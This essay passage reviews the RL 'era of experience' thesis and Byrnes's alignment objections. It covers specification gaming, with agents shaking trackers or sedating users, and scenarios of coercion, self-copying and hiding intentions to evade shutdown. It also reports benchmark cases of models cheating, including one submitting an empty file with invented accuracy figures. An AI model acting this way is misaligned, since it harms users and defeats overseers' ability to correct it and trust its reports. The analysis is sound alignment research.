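Suppose the network turns the fitness goal into this daily score, with invented weights:

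R = thousands of steps + 2 × hours of sleep − 0.5 × (resting heart rate − 60)

A user who takes 6,000 steps, sleeps seven hours and has a resting heart rate of 70 scores 6 + 14 − 5 = 15. Real improvement raises the score to 24. But the agent could raise it to 39 without improving the user's health, by having the step tracker attached to a machine that shakes it. If the user complains, training might cut the weight on steps from 1 to 0.1, which changes the score as follows.

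| Outcome | Steps | Sleep | Heart rate | First score | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6,000 | 7 hours | 70 | 15 | 9.6 |
| Real improvement | 10,000 | 8 hours | 64 | 24 | 15 |
| Shaken tracker | 30,000 | 7 hours | 70 | 39 | 12 |
| Sedatives | 4,000 | 12 hours | 70 | 23 | 19.4 |

After the correction, shaking the tracker earns less reward than real exercise, as intended, but sedating the user now earns the most. Another complaint could lead the network to stop rewarding sleep beyond eight hours, and further corrections might eventually produce a good measure of fitness. This can happen only if the user notices each problem before it does serious harm and the agent cannot influence the user's reports.

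### The safety benefits the essay claims

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from experience will increase some risks. Agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that think in non-human ways may be harder to understand. But they also claim that learning from experience has three safety benefits.

The agent could adapt to changes such as a hardware fault or a pandemic, and could notice when its behaviour was upsetting people and stop. Its designers could correct a bad reward function by trial and error, for example by changing a paperclip maximiser's reward once people showed concern. Physical experiments also take time, which may slow AI's self-improvement. Silver and Sutton compare correcting a reward to how people revise the goals they set for each other, and admit that in both cases "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

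Adaptability is a mixed benefit, because an agent that can learn to work around broken hardware might also learn to work around an off switch. Physical experiments do delay drug trials, but there is no such delay in mathematics or programming, where the agent can get its results from a computer. That leaves the correction of rewards as the main safety proposal. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *Is Human Data Enough?*, released on 10 April 2025, Silver described a system that would change its goals when it detected human distress. He said he did not claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research.

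### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes (2025) replied the same month in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agreed that powerful AI will probably consist of RL agents that learn from experience, but argued that no one knows, even in outline, how to write a reward function that would make such agents safe.

Byrnes's most direct objection is specification gaming, in which an agent scores well on the stated reward without doing what its designers wanted. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an RL agent collected points by driving in circles instead of racing. For the fitness goal, Byrnes imagined an agent that attaches the tracker to a paint shaker, drugs the user to increase sleep, or forces the user to exercise on pain of death. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results over five years could bribe the examiner, or acquire money and make copies of itself in case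 they proved useful. Adding human feedback to the reward gives the agent a motive to force or manipulate people into giving good feedback.

He argued that the two-level design does not solve this, because it only chooses among possible reward functions. If every combination of a hundred measured signals is dangerous when a powerful agent maximises it, a clever method of choosing the combination will not help.

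Byrnes also described a second failure, goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent's learned value function departs from the reward in unfamiliar situations. For example, some people never try an addictive drug because they judge that taking it would be bad, even though it would be rewarding, and some addicts take medicines that block the reward. This is good for those people, but a programmer would have trouble predicting an agent that edited its own reward in the same way. Further learning normally corrects a mistaken value, but it comes too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer.

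Researchers currently deal with both problems by trial and error. They train an agent, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward or the environment, and try again. Byrnes expected this to work well for some time and to produce profitable products, but to fail once an agent could plan well enough to anticipate the researchers' response. An agent that expected correction could hide its intentions or move somewhere that nobody could switch it off. Fixing the early warning signs might make matters worse, because everyone would think they had solved the problem.

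Byrnes expected an agent that learns almost entirely from rewards such as heart rates and exam results to be indifferent to people by default. Someone with no social instincts who sees another person queue for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but will want to queue only if they already want some. Understanding what others feel does not create concern for them either, since hunters can understand their prey without caring about it. Most people care about others because their innate drives make kindness and approval rewarding, while language models are mostly kind because they inherit human habits from pretraining. The agent would have neither source of kindness. Byrnes thinks a reward function that produces compassion probably exists, but nobody knows how to write it.

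This last argument depends heavily on how much the agent learns from people. Byrnes assumes that nearly all of its behaviour comes from RL, but Silver and Sutton want to combine self-discovery with the breadth of language models, and AlphaProof began with human proofs. An agent built on a pretrained model might keep some habits from pretraining. The argument about specification gaming does not rely on Byrnes's assumption, although the most extreme examples require an agent far more powerful than a fitness app.

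### Objections and measurements

One commenter on Byrnes's post thought that specification gaming would limit AI's abilities before it became dangerous. AlphaZero could not cheat its reward, but an RL agent rewarded for impressive research papers might learn to write bad papers that look good, and never become a capable scientist. Byrnes replied that a person could hold a reward button and press it only after confirming success, for example when the agent's earnings had reached the bank. He argued that this would be enough to train a very capable agent, provided it could learn from rare rewards, and would work until the agent could seize the button. He accepted that it would not produce trustworthy research on AI safety, because wrong arguments can persuade experts in that field.

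Another commenter argued that human feedback would fix the fitness examples, because the agent would be too weak to coerce anyone while its values were forming, and people would rate each attempt badly. Byrnes answered that AlphaZero learns early on that losing its queen is bad and still discovers when to sacrifice it. He said an agent able to run a company would have to explore in the same way. His analogy shows that early lessons need not be permanent, but an agent might get only one attempt at coercing its user, whereas AlphaZero could safely try a queen sacrifice millions of times.

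A third commenter suggested Silver would probably say that researchers would have time to solve the problem by trial and error before AI could do irreversible damage. Others hoped to rely on restricting what an untrusted agent can do and resetting its memory. Byrnes thought it was a bad plan to depend on containing hostile agents that keep getting more capable. Resetting memory would also remove the long stream of experience that the essay requires.

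Since then, researchers have measured specification gaming in language models on checkable tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs, such as analysing logs and building prediction programs, with shortcuts available. DeepSeek-V3, trained mainly by supervised learning after pretraining, took a forbidden shortcut in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by RL from the same pretrained base, did so in 13.9%. In one task, R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a model. It read the checking program, found that the checker never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

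The comparison supports Byrnes's view that RL can weaken the good habits a model gets from human text, but it doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because the two models' training differed in other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. Simple precautions, such as removing the grader's files from the agent's reach, cut the rate of cheating by 87.7% without reducing success. But some models that had behaved almost perfectly cheated more on harder versions of the tasks. In 72% of cheating cases, the model explicitly justified the cheating in its written reasoning. Researchers would lose that evidence if agents stopped reasoning in human language, as Silver and Sutton expect them to.

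It is harder to say whether trial and error still keeps up with newer models. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 successful attempts at five sets of tasks. Among the same 49 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, they found deliberate cheating on 24% of those that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 passed and 73% of those that its later model Fable 5 passed. The models usually cheated by finding the official solution in the project's saved history. The rate fell to 11% for Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did not cheat on any of the 96 tasks it passed, although its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on 68%.

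The fall fits Byrnes's prediction that ordinary debugging would work for a while, but the test conditions varied between models, and Luo and colleagues do not establish what caused it. When they tried to repair the tasks, blocking the route an agent had used could leave the same solution available by another route, much as reducing the weight on steps made sedatives attractive in the fitness example. They had to close off the information, run new agents on the repaired task and inspect the results. No agent got past the final repairs in their three case studies. They could do this because a programming task can be rebuilt and run again from the start, whereas a health assistant that has spent years with one user cannot be tested that way.

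## How the forecasts have fared since April 2025

Silver and Sutton expected experience to become the main source of improvement in AI and to generate far more data than the human data used in today's systems, but they set no date. Their two main examples, AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1, came out before the essay and were part of the evidence for the forecast, so they can't be used to test it.

### Where the improvement came from

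AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) says the system combines a pretrained language model with the AlphaZero algorithm. A separate network translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each statement and trained on each verified proof, so that it could attempt harder problems. It had 80 million formal statements to practise on, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Silver and Sutton write that AlphaProof was exposed to about 100,000 human proofs and then generated about 100 million of its own.

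At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A companion program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. But people had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. The ratio of a thousand machine proofs to each human proof also leaves out the text the language model had learned from beforehand.

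DeepSeek-R1-Zero used less human guidance. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from a pretrained model and gave it no human examples of reasoning. The model wrote a group of answers to each question, and a program rewarded correct final answers and the right format. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative methods without having been shown how.

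R1-Zero also mixed English with Chinese and was poor at following instructions. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, further supervised training and a final stage of RL based partly on human preferences. Its score on an instruction-following test rose from 46.6 to 83.3, while its AIME score rose only from 77.9% to 79.8%. An exact reward was enough to improve a pretrained model's mathematics, but DeepSeek still needed human examples and judgements to make the model pleasant to use.

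Public figures on how much compute now goes into RL are incomplete. Pretraining took 90–99% of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. The clearest later figure is for Cursor's programming model, Composer 1.5. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor disclosed using more compute on RL than had gone into pretraining the underlying model. Scale AI, which supplies training data to DeepMind and Meta, now works mostly on RL, as Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*. Neither company is a good guide to RL's share of compute at the largest laboratories.

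There is better evidence about results. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this number does not depend on the RL stage that follows. If a model's abilities improve while the loss stays still, something other than pretraining must be responsible. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from his article for four OpenAI models:

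| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss and gained 10 points over GPT-4o, while the reasoning model o1 gained 15.5 points with no reduction in loss. This fits SemiAnalysis' claim in *RL environments and RL for science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o and got 18 months of improvement from post-training and RL alone.

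Not all of that gain is due to RL, because reasoning models also use more computation to answer each question. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, speeding up in April 2024. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* acknowledges that heavier RL, longer reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months of each other. Its fourth measure, based on programming tasks with five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that RL training had not focused on such tasks.

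The timing of Anthropic's acceleration may also point to RL. In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Many people credited AI coding assistants, but nostalgebraist asked whether Anthropic had simply adopted large-scale RL for reasoning later than OpenAI.

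The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that this can continue cheaply. He estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more computation per answer takes about 10,000 times more RL compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little data on how RL scales and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. So far, the forecast looks right that many gains would come from RL, but less accurate about the kind of experience involved, since R1-Zero and AlphaProof learned from questions with checkable answers rather than from long interaction with the world.

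### Whether RL adds abilities or only makes them reliable

If RL only makes a model better at picking out answers it could already produce, then human data still limits what the model can do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that fails a problem on 98% of attempts therefore has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

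An invented example with two problems shows how a model can improve on one measure and get worse on the other.

| Model | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 2% | 2% | 2% | 87% |
| After RL | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL-trained models beat their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when each had one or a few attempts, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that the models had solved,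 and the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 out of 25, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. They also found that the base models already assigned reasonable probability to the reasoning that the RL-trained models produced.

The cause lies partly in the training method. In the algorithm behind R1-Zero, the learning signal for answer *i* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group:

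Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every answer in the group fails, every reward is 0, the average is 0, and so is every Aᵢ. The model learns nothing from that problem. With 16 answers per group and a 2% chance of success, this happens 72% of the time. With no chance of success it happens always, so the hardest problems teach the model least. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got round the difficulty by adding a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near the model's limit in each round of training. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Since a teacher supplied the missing ideas, this shows that RL can build on outside help, but not that it can do without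 it.

The strongest reply to Yue's group used no teacher. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote puzzles in a programming language they had invented, based on an old computer game about sorting robots, so the model could not have seen them in pretraining. A small language model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts. RL that rewarded only complete solutions failed, as the formula predicts. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the fraction of test cases its program passed, and after this warm-up returned to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply, and by the end it solved the whole family.

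This looks like more than making an existing skill more reliable. But it depends on a designer who can give partial credit, which is easy for a program with many tests and hard for a scientific idea that fails until the last step. The trained models in the study also remained weak on problems that needed a new kind of solution.

Interaction may help as well. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search documents for answers to questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the RL-trained agent solved five questions out of 100 that the base model could not, and missed one that the base model solved. With only six questions differing, this could easily be chance. The comparison with imitation is more persuasive. The RL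 agent solved nine questions missed by a model that had copied expert searches on the same training questions, and missed only one that the imitator solved.

The original pattern persists, however. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate by 2.1 percentage points with a single attempt, but lowered it from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64 attempts. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found the same pattern on AIME, but on logic puzzles that were probably rare in pretraining, RL expanded the range of problems the model could solve. Ordinary RL seems mainly to sharpen skills that pretraining covered well, and to add new ones when the reward can guide the model towards them.

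Better reliability may also, in practice, give an agent the ability to do long tasks it could not do before. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, will complete a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time.

### Whether language models can go beyond human knowledge

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models learn to imitate what people say, whereas an intelligent agent learns what will happen when it acts. He did not consider predicting the next word a goal, because it changes nothing in the world, and he said that without a goal no action is better than another. When Patel brought up the models' success at the Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics is different because working out the consequences of assumptions is a kind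 of computation, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned from experience.

Patel answered at more length the next month in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He saw imitation and RL as continuous, since predicting a word can be treated as a very short RL task. He argued that human data gives a model a starting point for RL, and that nobody had trained a model from scratch to solve Olympiad problems in ordinary language. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a related point in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). A zebra can run within hours of birth because much of that ability comes from evolution, and Karpathy regards pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution. "Reward is Enough" had already given a similar explanation of how a newborn gazelle can flee, so Karpathy's point weakens Sutton's dismissal of language models more than it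 weakens the 2021 hypothesis.

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Sutton granted that current systems are useful and have created real economic value, but still argued that they pass on human knowledge and cannot discover any themselves, as Jin (金, 2026) reported in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*. He again attributed this to their lack of goals and rewards, and cited AlphaGo and AlphaProof as evidence that learning from experience works.

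Less than two months later, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson (2026) described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, cannot be computed with comparably few additions and multiplications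 to another such quantity, the determinant.

These results contradict what Sutton said in Shanghai, if "current systems" includes the ones that produced them. They do not contradict the 2025 essay's narrower claim that a system trained only to imitate people cannot surpass them, because leading language models no longer learn only by imitation. Kaplan describes RL as the second stage of their training, in which they learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Such models have rewards, so Sutton's description fits pretraining better than it fits the finished models.

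It is harder to say how much credit RL deserves. Kaplan describes the general method but not how much each stage contributed to any one proof. Mathematics suits RL unusually well because a proof checker gives an exact reward with little computation, and the essay's argument from AlphaProof suggests that discoveries would come there first. But the models started from mathematics they had learned in pretraining. The scale of the search matters too. 10,000 agents working for 88 hours amount to about a century of continuous work, and the pass@k results show that enough attempts can make an unlikely success likely. Separating these causes would require running the pretrained base model with the same number of agents for the same time. If Buckmaster is right, people also deserve part of the credit for the Navier–Stokes proof.

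The two proofs therefore support RL as part of a system that begins with human text, and they are strong evidence that starting there is not a dead end. They provide little evidence about Sutton's distinction between mathematics and the physical world. In *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, Harris (2025) reports the physicist Kyle Cranmer's view that RL works well where experiments are fast and nearly free, while experiments on real equipment take time and money. Fellow panellist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad gave the example of steering protons at CERN, where one mistake could melt the beam pipe. Silver, also on the panel, agreed that RL belongs where an agent can learn from small mistakes before it makes large ones.

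### Learning after deployment

The forecast that agents would learn through one long stream of experience has fared worst. A deployed language model can use what a user told it earlier in a conversation, and many products save notes that the model reads later. Neither process changes the network. Companies may train a later version on records of use, but until then the model does not get better at its job the way a new employee does. Saved notes are a modest success under the essay's broad definition of adapting, but not if the standard is an agent whose skills keep growing. Patel, who disagreed with Sutton about imitation, agreed with him that this lack of continued learning is a serious gap.

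Some systems come closer. During the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof kept training by proving variations of the contest problems, which it generated itself, until it found a full solution. It was learning while in use, but only for days and for one set of problems. Cursor's Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, learns from a much larger stream of experience. Cursor (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described releasing new versions to users often and training on whether they accepted the suggestions. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The company uses experience from all its users to retrain a shared model, so no single agent accumulates its own history. The reward is also only partly grounded, since a programmer usually accepts a suggestion before running the code.

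Silver and Sutton have now both started companies to pursue the parts of their thesis that the large laboratories have neglected. Sutton left John Carmack's Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with his collaborator Khurram Javed. According to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026), the lab aims to build an agent that learns continuously while it runs and uses about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas. Although his own thesis relies on learning methods that scale, this criticism suggests that he does not expect more RL on today's networks to be enough.

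Silver's Ineffable Intelligence has far more money. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion, Europe's largest seed investment ever, at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn reported that by September it had hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues, three of whom had worked with him on AlphaStar, the program that mastered StarCraft II. An agent that became broadly capable without pretraining on human text would be a much cleaner test of the 2021 conjecture than AlphaProof or R1-Zero. Neither company appears to have published results as of December 2026.
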